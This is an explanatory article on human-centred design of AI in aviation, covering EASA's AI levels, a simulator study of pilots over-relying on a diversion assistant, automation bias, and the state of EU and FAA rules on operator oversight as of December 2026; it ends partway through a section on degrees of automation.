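# Human-centred design of AI in aviation: ensuring that operators understand its limits and can intervene in time

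## What operators are expected to do when AI enters the cockpit or control room

Human-centred design of AI in aviation means building AI systems around the pilots, air traffic controllers and traffic managers who will work with them. They should know what a system can and cannot do, and be able to intervene in time when it goes wrong. The practice grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, which shaped cockpits and control rooms long before they contained machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. Its 2024 Concept Paper, which is guidance and not yet law, names human factors as one of four building blocks of trustworthy AI. EASA's term for an operator, the person who uses a system in operation, is "end user".

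### A diversion to Hanover

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight simulator study with 32 professional pilots. They were flying from Egypt and were about an hour from Hamburg when a power failure closed the airport, so they had to choose somewhere else to land. Each pilot had a tablet that listed the surrounding airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. For sixteen of the pilots, the tablet also recommended up to three airports, with Hanover ranked first. Eight of those sixteen had already used the tablet in normal flight, when it marked possible problems at the airports around them. The other eight got only the recommendations.

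Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg, and passengers can easily travel on from there by land. But the assistant did not account for traffic. Every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs a runway, and Hanover filled up in the real event behind the scenario.

Six of the eight pilots who got recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did three of the eight who had both kinds of help and one of the eight who had the same table with no AI support. The traffic problem was not obscure, since the researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what the table showed, and a focus group of four other pilots had raised the problem unprompted. The groups were small, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated risk with recommendations alone was six times the risk with no AI support, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 39.

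To avoid the mistake, a pilot had to know that the assistant did not account for traffic, notice that traffic mattered in this case, and be able to go elsewhere. Going elsewhere was easy because Berlin was open, nobody was in a hurry, and the tablet had no control over the aircraft. Most of the pilots who were given only recommendations did not notice that traffic mattered. The two in that group who considered traffic were among the three who set the recommendations aside and started from their own ideas.

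### Three expectations that come apart

Regulators expect the design to suit human abilities, and the operator to understand the system's limits and be able to intervene in time. Intervention means any action that rejects, corrects, overrides or disconnects the system. People often summarise these expectations as "human in the loop". In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that putting a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

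The Hanover pilots could intervene, and they had been told the relevant limit in advance. The groups differed in the display they used. A display that opened with an answer led pilots to check that answer, but it did not include traffic among the things to check. So the design can fail operators even when they know the system's limits and have time to intervene.

Pilots can like a display without fully understanding it. In the same study, 30 of the 32 pilots praised the quick overview the tablet gave them, but 17 were unsure exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot who guesses wrong about the reserve will misread every row of the table, however readable it is, while remaining free to choose any airport on it.

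A controller can fail to intervene in time even when the display is clear and they know the AI tool's weak points. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a control tower prototype from HAIKU, an EU research project, that uses a neural network to order arrivals and departures at a single-runway airport. The tool displays the sequence on the controller's electronic flight strips and explains changes on request. If the controller does nothing, it puts the change into effect after a short time. In a hypothetical case, the controller spends those seconds talking to a pilot in difficulty, and the new sequence goes ahead.

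Evidence that operators can meet one expectation therefore does little to show that they can meet the others. A controller who scores well on a knowledge test may still not have enough time to intervene, and operators given an override button may not notice a reason to press it.

### How a learned component differs from an autopilot

Engineers write the rules of a conventional autopilot. To hold an altitude, the software compares the measured altitude with the selected one and moves the control surfaces according to a formula that engineers chose for documented reasons. The code may be complicated, but as Kirwan puts it, a software analyst can explain it completely, and given stable inputs it does exactly what it was programmed to do.

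In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing rules. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists camera-based landing guidance among the concrete uses of machine learning in aviation. In supervised learning, the usual method, developers collect images and label where the runway is. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer freezes before approval, so they do not learn in flight. A frozen model can still behave unexpectedly, because nobody has tested it on every image it will receive.

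Aviation safety assessments normally treat only hardware as liable to random failure and assign no failure probability to software. If developers follow recognised methods, assessors accept that the risk of a harmful error is low enough. Those methods trace the code's behaviour back to written requirements. A learned model's behaviour can be traced only as far as its data, which undermines the assumption that these methods are sufficient. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the data were correct and representative and that the model performs well on unseen operational data.

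A machine-learning component's performance depends on its operating conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers designed and tested the component. EASA distinguishes it from the broader operational domain of the whole system, because a model needs a much finer description than an aircraft does. Conditions can also interact. For example, a runway detector might cope with low sun and with a wet surface but not with both at once. Staying within the ODD also does not guarantee good advice. In the Hanover case, weather, runways and fuel could all have been within the range that the assistant's designers had in mind, and the advice would still have been poor because a factor that mattered was never an input.

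A learned model may give no sign of trouble outside its ODD. It returns an output for any input, and Zhang and colleagues point out that models can be wrong with high confidence. A conventional autopilot, by contrast, will typically disconnect and sound a warning when it loses a valid sensor signal. However, some models can estimate their own uncertainty, and EASA expects such estimates to feed monitoring functions. Conventional automation can also go wrong without indicating the cause, and MCAS, the flight-control function behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, contained no machine learning. The difference is that engineers can in principle list the conditions under which a written rule will misfire, whereas for a learned model they have to estimate those conditions by testing.

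### Who decides: EASA's AI levels

How much the operator has to do depends on what the AI system is allowed to do by itself. EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the human and the system, and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other's approval.

| AI level | What the system does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction | Sorting engine-sensor recordings |
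| 1A | Helps the operator acquire or analyse information | Full | Predicting aircraft climb and descent rates for air traffic control |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and may take decisions under the operator's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off by going around |
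| 2B | Takes some decisions with relative independence and reshares tasks with the operator in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself under limited oversight | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet whose supervisor ends one drone's flight when an alert sounds |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None | A delivery drone that nobody supervises |

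The examples for Levels 1B to 3A are EASA's own, and the one for 1A comes from its list of use cases. The examples for Levels 0 and 3B are illustrations. The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1A to 2B. EASA's 2026 wording of the scheme includes Level 0, and in June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper that extends to Level 3, where the operator may be remote or absent.

An AI level describes the most a system can do, and it stays the same throughout a flight even if the crew switches to a simpler mode. EASA rates safety criticality separately. Assigning a level takes some judgement. COMBI, another HAIKU prototype, uses supervised learning to find up to three diversion airports in under a minute, a search that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The crew then picks one. This sounds like Level 1B under EASA's boundary test, but Kirwan rates COMBI 2A/2B because the pilots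 can question its proposals and negotiate over them. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

The operator's "full" authority at Level 2A may be less complete than the term suggests. Kirwan rates the tower assistant that acts when the controller does not respond as a 2A system. The controller can overrule every change, but that authority lapses whenever the controller is too busy to use it. EASA requires that operators throughout Level 2 be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system, and they remain accountable throughout. At higher levels, meeting this requirement depends more on operators staying attentive, but the system gives them little reason to do so.

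### Why monitoring is hard

One human tendency that recurs in the research is automation bias, which means following automated advice, or missing what automation fails to report, despite contrary evidence. The Hanover pilots showed it, though Zhang and colleagues call it overreliance. It may occur even without a recommendation. Another group of eight pilots saw only coloured hints, which marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and four of them went to Hanover without considering traffic. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but one of these pilots said that red never looks good, while agreeing that the runway was fine.

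The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a system lose awareness and readiness, so they are slow to take over. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*. She noted that process plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

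Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose faults both fade without use, so a once experienced operator may be inexperienced when they have to take over. By then something is already wrong, and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer was given the job because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has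 no sound basis for checking those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### What older evidence can say about AI

Bainbridge wrote about computers that followed written rules, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The Hanover experiment is recent and used working airline pilots, but it did not involve machine learning either. Its recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. They argue that the formula had so many criteria that pilots could not see why an airport ranked first any better than they could have with a neural network. The comparison is fair with respect to opacity, but the formula's designers knew about its blind spot and could state it in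 a sentence. A learned system may have blind spots that nobody has found yet, so the experiment probably overstates operators' chances of understanding such a system's limits.

There is less evidence on systems that do learn. Among these are the HAIKU prototypes, which licensed pilots and controllers have tried in simulators. One prototype detects from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance that a pilot is startled, then highlights the instrument the pilot should be looking at. Kirwan reports that in simulated lightning strikes it helped airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly. That result doesn't show what a startled pilot would do if the assistant highlighted the wrong instrument. More independent systems have no service record. Kirwan wrote that, as of 2025, no AI in civil aviation shared tasks with pilots and negotiated over them on its own initiative.

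How far the older findings apply to AI depends on what they are about. Lapses of attention, fading skill and the time it takes to rebuild a picture of the situation are human limits, and there is no obvious reason for them to change because a machine learned its behaviour. The effort of checking advice seems just as unlikely to change. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made their own decisions and checking the computer added to their work. When Zhang and colleagues gave pilots a scenario in which a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, those who received only AI recommendations decided no faster than those with no AI support.

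The older remedies are less suited to learned models. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and wanted a computer under close human supervision to make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator could follow. A learned model does neither unless designers add something to it, and Kirwan doubts that any amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow its calculations. Simulator practice is also limited, because instructors can rehearse only the failures they know about, a problem Bainbridge had already seen with conventional plants. Kirwan reports an argument that AI remains "just more automation" up to about Level 2A and becomes something new at 2B, when it starts to share decisions. That seems roughly right for authority and teamwork, but opacity can arise at Level 1, as soon as a learned system gives advice that the pilot cannot trace.

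## Finding which requirements apply and how binding they are

An applicant seeking approval for an AI system in European aviation must deal with similar-looking documents that differ greatly in legal force. The main aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 or the "Basic Regulation", sets broad essential requirements. The European Commission adds detail to these in binding regulations on airworthiness, flight operations, air traffic management and other areas. EASA's certification specifications rank below these regulations and are not law in themselves, but they bind an applicant once EASA includes them in the product's certification basis, the list of requirements the applicant must show the product meets. EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance, which applicants may replace with another adequate method, and non-binding guidance. In the United States, the FAA writes its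 airworthiness standards directly into federal regulations.

### The flight deck rule

The most detailed binding requirement on human factors in airliner cockpits predates all the AI documents. EASA added CS 25.1302 to its specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007, and the FAA adopted a closely matching rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. Both cover equipment installed for the flight crew to use from their seats. The applicant must show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can use it to perform its intended tasks safely. Controls and information must be clear, and usable in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of those tasks. The equipment's behaviour, where it matters in operation, must be "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors that designers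 can reasonably expect in service.

A neural network that drives a cockpit display is installed equipment like any other, so the rule applies even though it never mentions AI. The requirement for predictable behaviour is probably the hardest for a learned component to meet. Engineers can argue that pilots only need to predict what the equipment does in operation, for example that a landing display always removes the runway outline when the camera image is too poor. That argument holds only if the monitoring function reliably detects poor images. The rule also has no specific provision for telling the crew why a system recommended something, which is covered by EASA's explanation objectives for AI. AMC 25.1302, the accompanying means of compliance, describes how to test a design with crews.

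The rule covers only installed equipment, so it does not apply to the portable tablet the Hanover pilots used. In the EU, such a device comes under the air operations rules. Before using an app that could affect safety, an airline must show its authority that it has assessed the risks and checked the interface against human factors principles. The assessment is therefore the responsibility of the airline rather than the manufacturer, and the airline will usually know much less about how the developer trained the model.

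Section 25.1302 does not automatically cover aircraft types approved before it existed. An AI function added to an older type may have to meet it, depending on how extensive the change is. Congress reformed US certification in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes, partly because of manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots would react, but 25.1302 remains the general US rule on flight deck equipment.

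### Air traffic control lacks an equivalent

In the 2024 Concept Paper, EASA acknowledged that EU air traffic management rules contain no general human factors requirement for equipment design. One sentence in the Basic Regulation calls for designers of these systems to take account of the limits of human capabilities and performance. EU rule-makers have not developed that sentence into anything like 25.1302, which sets separate requirements for information, predictability, intervention and error.

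Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which binds air traffic service providers, gives controllers some protection. A provider must assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", which the regulation defines as procedures, people and equipment together. Its assessment of a new AI tool must therefore cover the controllers who will use it. But the provider assesses the tool for its own operation, often after the manufacturer has settled the design.

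The HAIKU tower assistant, for example, acts if the controller does not respond within a short time. The manufacturer of a comparable cockpit system would have to show that the crew could intervene in a manner suited to the task, but no general design rule requires the manufacturer of a tower system to show the same for controllers. The provider would have to ask, in its own safety assessment, whether a busy controller can respond in time, and a national authority would have to notice if the provider had not.

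### What the AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI across the economy and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Articles 13 and 14 are the closest to what aviation regulators expect of operators. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with this summer's amendments marked.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, which in aviation would be airlines or air traffic service providers. The system must come with instructions that include its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. A clear manual sent to the airline's engineering department could satisfy much of Article 13 without changing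 anything on the pilot's display.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The design must let them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

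It is unusual for a law to name automation bias. But awareness alone looks like a weak defence, because many Hanover pilots overlooked a limit that the researchers had told them about. A stop button also helps less in aviation than in a factory, because an aircraft cannot simply halt and somebody or something still has to fly it.

Neither article applies directly to an aircraft manufacturer. Annex I of the AI Act lists existing EU product laws in two sections, and aviation legislation is in Section B. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. One of the few provisions that still apply is Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. A manufacturer whose cockpit AI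 has no usable override may well fail certification, but it will not have breached Article 14.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The European Parliament's resolution of 16 June 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), approved a text already agreed with the Council. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

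The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delays change little for aviation, because those requirements were never going to apply to it directly. Article 108 took effect early, on 27 July 2026 instead of 2 August.

A less noticed amendment, to Article 108, matters more. The article originally covered the Commission's powers over airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extends the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which concern air operations, aerodromes, and the training and licensing of pilots and controllers. The Omnibus's recitals describe this as a technical correction that should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. The change is useful for operators because a pilot's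 understanding of an AI system's limits depends on training and airline procedures as well as on the equipment, and the original article left out training and procedures.

"Taken into account" is still a loose obligation. The same regulation moved machinery to Section B alongside aviation, but it requires the Commission to adopt machinery rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. It sets no such deadline for aviation. The law firm A&O Shearman expects sector rules to absorb the AI Act's requirements gradually and advises companies to expect new acts over time (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That is probably right, but it gives applicants no date to plan around.

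The Omnibus also redefined "safety component", and the new definition may exclude some advisory tools. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the recitals, a system intended solely to assist users does not have a safety function. The developer of a diversion assistant could argue that its product only assists the pilots, who remain free to land anywhere. The counterargument is that bad advice about where to land endangers people if pilots follow it when fuel is short. The regulation does not settle this, though the Hanover results weaken the developer's argument.

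If such a tool is not high-risk, the carve-out in Article 2(2) does not cover it, and on a literal reading the Act's general provisions apply to it directly, including Article 4 on AI literacy. The Omnibus softened Article 4, so providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An airline could therefore have a direct duty under the Act to help pilots understand a minor advisory tool but no equivalent duty for a high-risk one, for which it would have to look to aviation's own training rules.

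### EASA's proposed specifications

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its attempt to translate the AI Act into aviation terms. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it is the first part of a two-stage proposal.

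The specifications carry the prefix DS.AI. According to the summary in 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, they cover AI Levels 1 and 2. The proposal excludes:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning in operation
- hybrid AI, which combines learned models with explicit reasoning, where its safety impact is high
- AI verification tools whose results no human checks independently

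These exclusions cover some of the systems for which human intervention matters most. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is in scope as a Level 2A system, but it is excluded because of its criticality if a failure close to the ground could be catastrophic. Excluded systems are not banned, but an applicant would have to agree requirements for them with EASA case by case, much as now.

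Within the proposal's scope, DS.AI.130 calls for a risk assessment that grades hazards from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact). The result determines the assurance level, from AL2 to AL6, and more serious risks require more evidence. AL1 is presumably missing because the proposal excludes catastrophic failures.

DS.AI.170, the specification on human-centred design, calls for operational explainability, meaning understandable, relevant and timely information on how the system reached its result. It also covers shared situational awareness between the person and the system, the reallocation of tasks between them during operation, and the management of errors. CS 25.1302 already covers error management, but explainability and task-sharing go further than that older rule. Explainability also goes further than Article 13 of the AI Act in one respect, because the explanation has to reach the person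 using the system and not just the organisation that bought it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than operational explainability. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also says that labelling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. A neural network could be operationally explainable, giving a pilot a useful and timely reason for its advice, while its internal calculations remain impossible to follow. If the association means that those calculations must themselves be understandable, it would still consider many learned systems that meet DS.AI.170 unsuitable.

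For air traffic control, the proposal could fill part of the gap in equipment design. The specifications are generic, and *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking task, lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those to be amended. The rules would be slightly inconsistent, because an AI sequencing tool would have to meet a detailed human factors specification, while a conventional tool used alongside it, with the same authority and short response window, would not.

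None of this is binding yet. Comments closed on 10 February 2026, and the specifications still need binding aviation rules that refer to them. The second proposal is meant to supply those rules. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but the list of recent AI work that EASA gave Asia-Pacific regulators in September included the first proposal and not the second. According to Waller, the current phase of EASA's programme, which includes this rulemaking, runs until 2027. Binding rules before then look unlikely because the second proposal will need its own consultation.

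### Guidance that can become binding

Until those rules exist, EASA's most detailed account of the operator's role is Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, from March 2024. It is guidance, so an applicant can in principle ignore it, but this may be difficult in practice because the authority can impose special conditions. A special condition is an extra requirement, binding for the project, that the authority writes when a product has a novel feature that the existing specifications do not cover adequately. EASA wrote in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

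The UK has taken the same approach. In its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority found that two general paragraphs on aircraft systems in the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover machine learning. It drew on EASA's framework, which aims in part to enable operators to trust the system. An applicant with a machine-learning function for the cockpit should therefore ask the authority early on which parts of the guidance will be included in the certification basis, since the applicant can't tell this from the label "guidance".

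Proposed Issue 3, which includes guidance on Level 3, is further from having any force. EASA released it on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. On 5 December 2026, EASA's website still described it as a proposal. Proposed Issue 3 also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. Issue 02 covered neither technique.

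All four building blocks of EASA's framework apply at Level 3, but not all to the same depth. mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper* explains that every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis, which describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The work on AI assurance, human-centred design and the remaining block varies with the system's criticality and AI level. This flexibility makes sense, since an unsupervised drone needs no cockpit display, but it also means that much depends at Level 3 on whether the initial analysis correctly identifies if a person has a role. CS 25.1302 is little help in deciding this because it assumes a seated crew. NPA 2025-07 does not help either because it only covers systems up to Level 2, so there is currently no proposed specification to support the Level 3 guidance.

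### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's levels or DS.AI specifications. Its main statement on the subject is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 strategy on AI in aircraft and related systems in flight. The FAA calls it a living document, but Version I appears to be the latest. The roadmap places no obligations on applicants. One of its principles is to work with existing safety requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate, so 25.1302 and the other airworthiness rules still apply in the United States.

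In its approach to human factors, the FAA treats AI as another form of automation. It wants problems between people and automation handled as human factors problems, not AI problems, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not. This lets designers apply aviation's decades of experience with confusing modes and poor alerts to systems that contain neural networks. The FAA cites ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance standard, as an example of machine learning already in use. Its developers used machine learning to build the risk models that replaced the earlier system's scenario-based design.

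The exception is hard to apply because the FAA does not say how an applicant should decide whether AI has introduced a new risk for the operator. Opacity is an obvious candidate for such a risk. The FAA considers it important for pilots to have a solid understanding of the automation's "modes, operation, and malfunction", but a manual for a learned system cannot cover malfunctions that the developer has not yet found. The roadmap treats the lack of an agreed method for assuring AI as the problem to be solved, and has no counterpart to EASA's objectives on what to tell the operator.

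The two agencies also disagree about terminology, and some of the disagreement is substantive. EASA writes of human-AI teaming and virtual co-pilots, while the FAA rules out such terms. In the FAA's view, AI cannot be a co-pilot or part of crew resource management, the practice by which a crew shares information and tasks, because people who think of software as a colleague will expect it to fail as a human would. The FAA also says pilots must understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with AI. Kirwan, however, described the COMBI prototype as offering negotiation. The FAA's warning about how software fails is sound, but a system that lets a pilot question its proposals may also help the pilot find their weak points, whatever the exchange is called.

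The more practical difference between the FAA and EASA is where they place responsibility. The FAA states that as automation takes over people's tasks, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer, who must specify which duties remain with people. EASA keeps operators accountable throughout Level 2. A manufacturer that wants both agencies to approve the same system will need a description of the pilot's duties that satisfies both, and it would be wise to write this before designing the interface.

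The FAA also makes no prediction in its roadmap about how fast aviation will adopt AI, whereas EASA, in its own roadmap, anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

The FAA runs air traffic control itself. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of AI in the FAA's own information systems for controlling traffic and managing its flow. It advises the organisation that buys and operates the equipment, so it does not close the American side of the gap by regulation either. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which includes the FAA, issued a policy in August that governs its staff's internal use of AI but sets no certification standard for manufacturers.

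### Status in December 2026

| Document | Status | What it asks about the human role | Must an applicant follow it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 (US) | In force since 2013 | Trained crews can do their tasks, predict the equipment's behaviour, intervene and manage errors | Yes, for installed flight deck equipment on new types of large aeroplane |
| CS 25.1302 (EU) | In force since 2007 | Essentially the same | Yes, once it is in the certification basis |
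| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | In force | Air traffic service providers consider people as well as equipment when they assess a change | Yes for the provider, but it sets no general human factors requirement for equipment design |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Apply to other regulated products from August 2028 | Clear instructions for deployers; people can understand, override and stop the system | No, they reach aviation only through Article 108 |
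| AI Act, Article 108, and the additions in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Apply since 27 July 2026 | The Commission takes the high-risk requirements into account in new aviation rules | No, the duty is the Commission's |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Applies since February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | Probably, for aviation AI that is not high-risk |
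| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in February 2026 | Explainability, shared awareness, task allocation and error management at Levels 1 and 2 | No |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Detailed human factors and explainability objectives at Levels 1 and 2 | Only where a special condition makes it binding |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Extends the guidance to Level 3, with a remote or absent operator | No |
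| FAA roadmap | Strategy, Version I, 2024 | Pilots understand the automation and its malfunctions; designers state which duties remain with people | No, but the existing regulations it relies on are binding |

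## Assigning the human a role that a person can perform

The flight deck rule takes the crew's tasks as given and concerns whether the equipment suits them. Somebody has to settle those tasks earlier, usually before there is a display to test. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the applicant starts by identifying everyone who will use the system and writing down their goals and main tasks. The applicant also records in a concept of operations how the work is divided between these users and the machine, then chooses an AI level and justifies it.

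### From a task list to a job

A task such as "taxi to the runway" is too broad to assign as a whole. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each function to a different degree. Designers can usually merge the first two and ask, for every task, who senses, who decides and who acts.

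Automatic taxiing is one of EASA's use cases, though the breakdown of tasks here is only an illustration. To follow the route, cameras detect the painted centreline, and software calculates the steering and turns the nosewheel. The clearance comes by radio, so the pilots hear it, interpret it and enter the route. The pilots and the system share the task of avoiding collisions. The software brakes if an obstacle detector finds something, and the pilots also keep watch and brake if the detector misses one. The pilots direct the system and can stop it at any point, so it appears to be Level 2A.

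In principle, the pilots have little to do except watch for what the detector misses, but they also have checklists to run and a departure to prepare, and an airline would buy the system partly to free them for that work. They will probably spend the freed time looking down, so the detector's backup will be a person who is reading a screen. The AI level does not capture this problem because it records who holds authority, not what the pilots are doing from minute to minute.

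EASA's question of whether the human role is realistic becomes easier to answer when the designer breaks it into smaller ones:

- What will the operator be doing in the minute before the system needs help?
- What can the operator see or know that the system cannot?
- How many decisions will reach the operator in a busy hour, and how long does it take to check one properly?
- If the system drops out at the worst moment, can the people on duty do its work as well as their own?

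The designer should check whether a person can perform the role in normal operation and, separately, in abnormal operation, since the answers often differ. In normal taxiing, the pilots have time to look up. After a late runway change in heavy rain, they have less time and the detector is more likely to miss something. But boredom is a problem in normal operation. An air traffic management professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University told ABC 17 News that people lose vigilance "very quickly".

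If the answer to any of these questions is no, the designer needs to change the allocation. Adding a line to the manual that tells pilots to remain vigilant doesn't change the job. The airline could keep one pilot's eyes outside during automatic taxiing, which gives up some of the benefit. The manufacturer could restrict the system to conditions in which the detector performs well, or add an independent detector so that less depends on the pilots. Each option has a drawback, which is a good reason to go through the questions before building the interface.

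### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA divides Level 2 according to how the person and the system work together. In cooperation, Level 2A, the system helps the operator reach the operator's own goal. The division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the system reports what it has decided or done. The two do not need a shared picture of the situation, and communication matters less. In collaboration, Level 2B, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and solve the problem jointly. They need a shared picture of the situation and can change strategy and reassign tasks as they go, so communication is essential.

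An automatic landing shows the difference between Levels 2A and 2B. At Level 2A, the pilot starts the landing, the system flies it, and the pilot knows beforehand who does what. At Level 2B, the system might detect a rising crosswind and suggest another runway. If the pilot prefers to hold for ten minutes, the system might offer to handle the radio while the pilot recalculates the fuel. Instead of supervising a known procedure, the pilot has to keep track of an arrangement that may have changed in the last five minutes.

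EASA's human factors objectives set out what such a system should be able to do. Under the first, HF-01, the applicant should give the system the ability to build its own representation of the situation. The later objectives depend on this representation. Suppose a pilot hears a clearance to 6,000 feet and the system has registered 5,000. If the system holds the cleared altitude as an explicit value, it can display the value or compare it with what the pilot has selected, so the pilot or the system can catch the error. A neural network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands may hold no such value that an engineer can identify, in which case its developers would have to add one.

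The objectives that follow ask for a system that can:

- strengthen the operator's own awareness of the situation and support a shared one
- ask the operator to cross-check a decision where procedures require validation
- spot a poor strategy in a complex but normal situation and argue for a better one
- in an abnormal situation, share its diagnosis, its proposed remedy and the likely consequences
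- detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, then alert and assist
- propose alternatives and defend them
- change the division of tasks, or accept the operator's change to it

This is roughly what a captain would want from a good first officer, and it is a lot to ask of software. Some of the objectives also create work for the operator. Every cross-check interrupts somebody, and a system that wrongly detects poor decisions in a time-critical situation will distract a pilot who was doing fine. EASA lists managing shared authority among the challenges its guidance addresses. Its example for pilots, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima, is a "virtual use case" that EASA invented to show how the objectives would apply, so it is not evidence that a real system would meet them or that real pilots would keep up with one.

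A designer who honestly reviews the task list may find that Level 2A gives the operator a better job. Its fixed division of tasks is less flexible, but pilots can learn it, instructors can test it, and crews working at night don't have to remember who agreed to do what. Level 2B makes more sense when the situation varies too much for a fixed division to work.

### What happens when the machine does more

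Designers need to know what they give up when they move a task from the person to the machine. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when automation takes on a later stage of the task, moving from handling information towards taking action, or when it does more within one stage.

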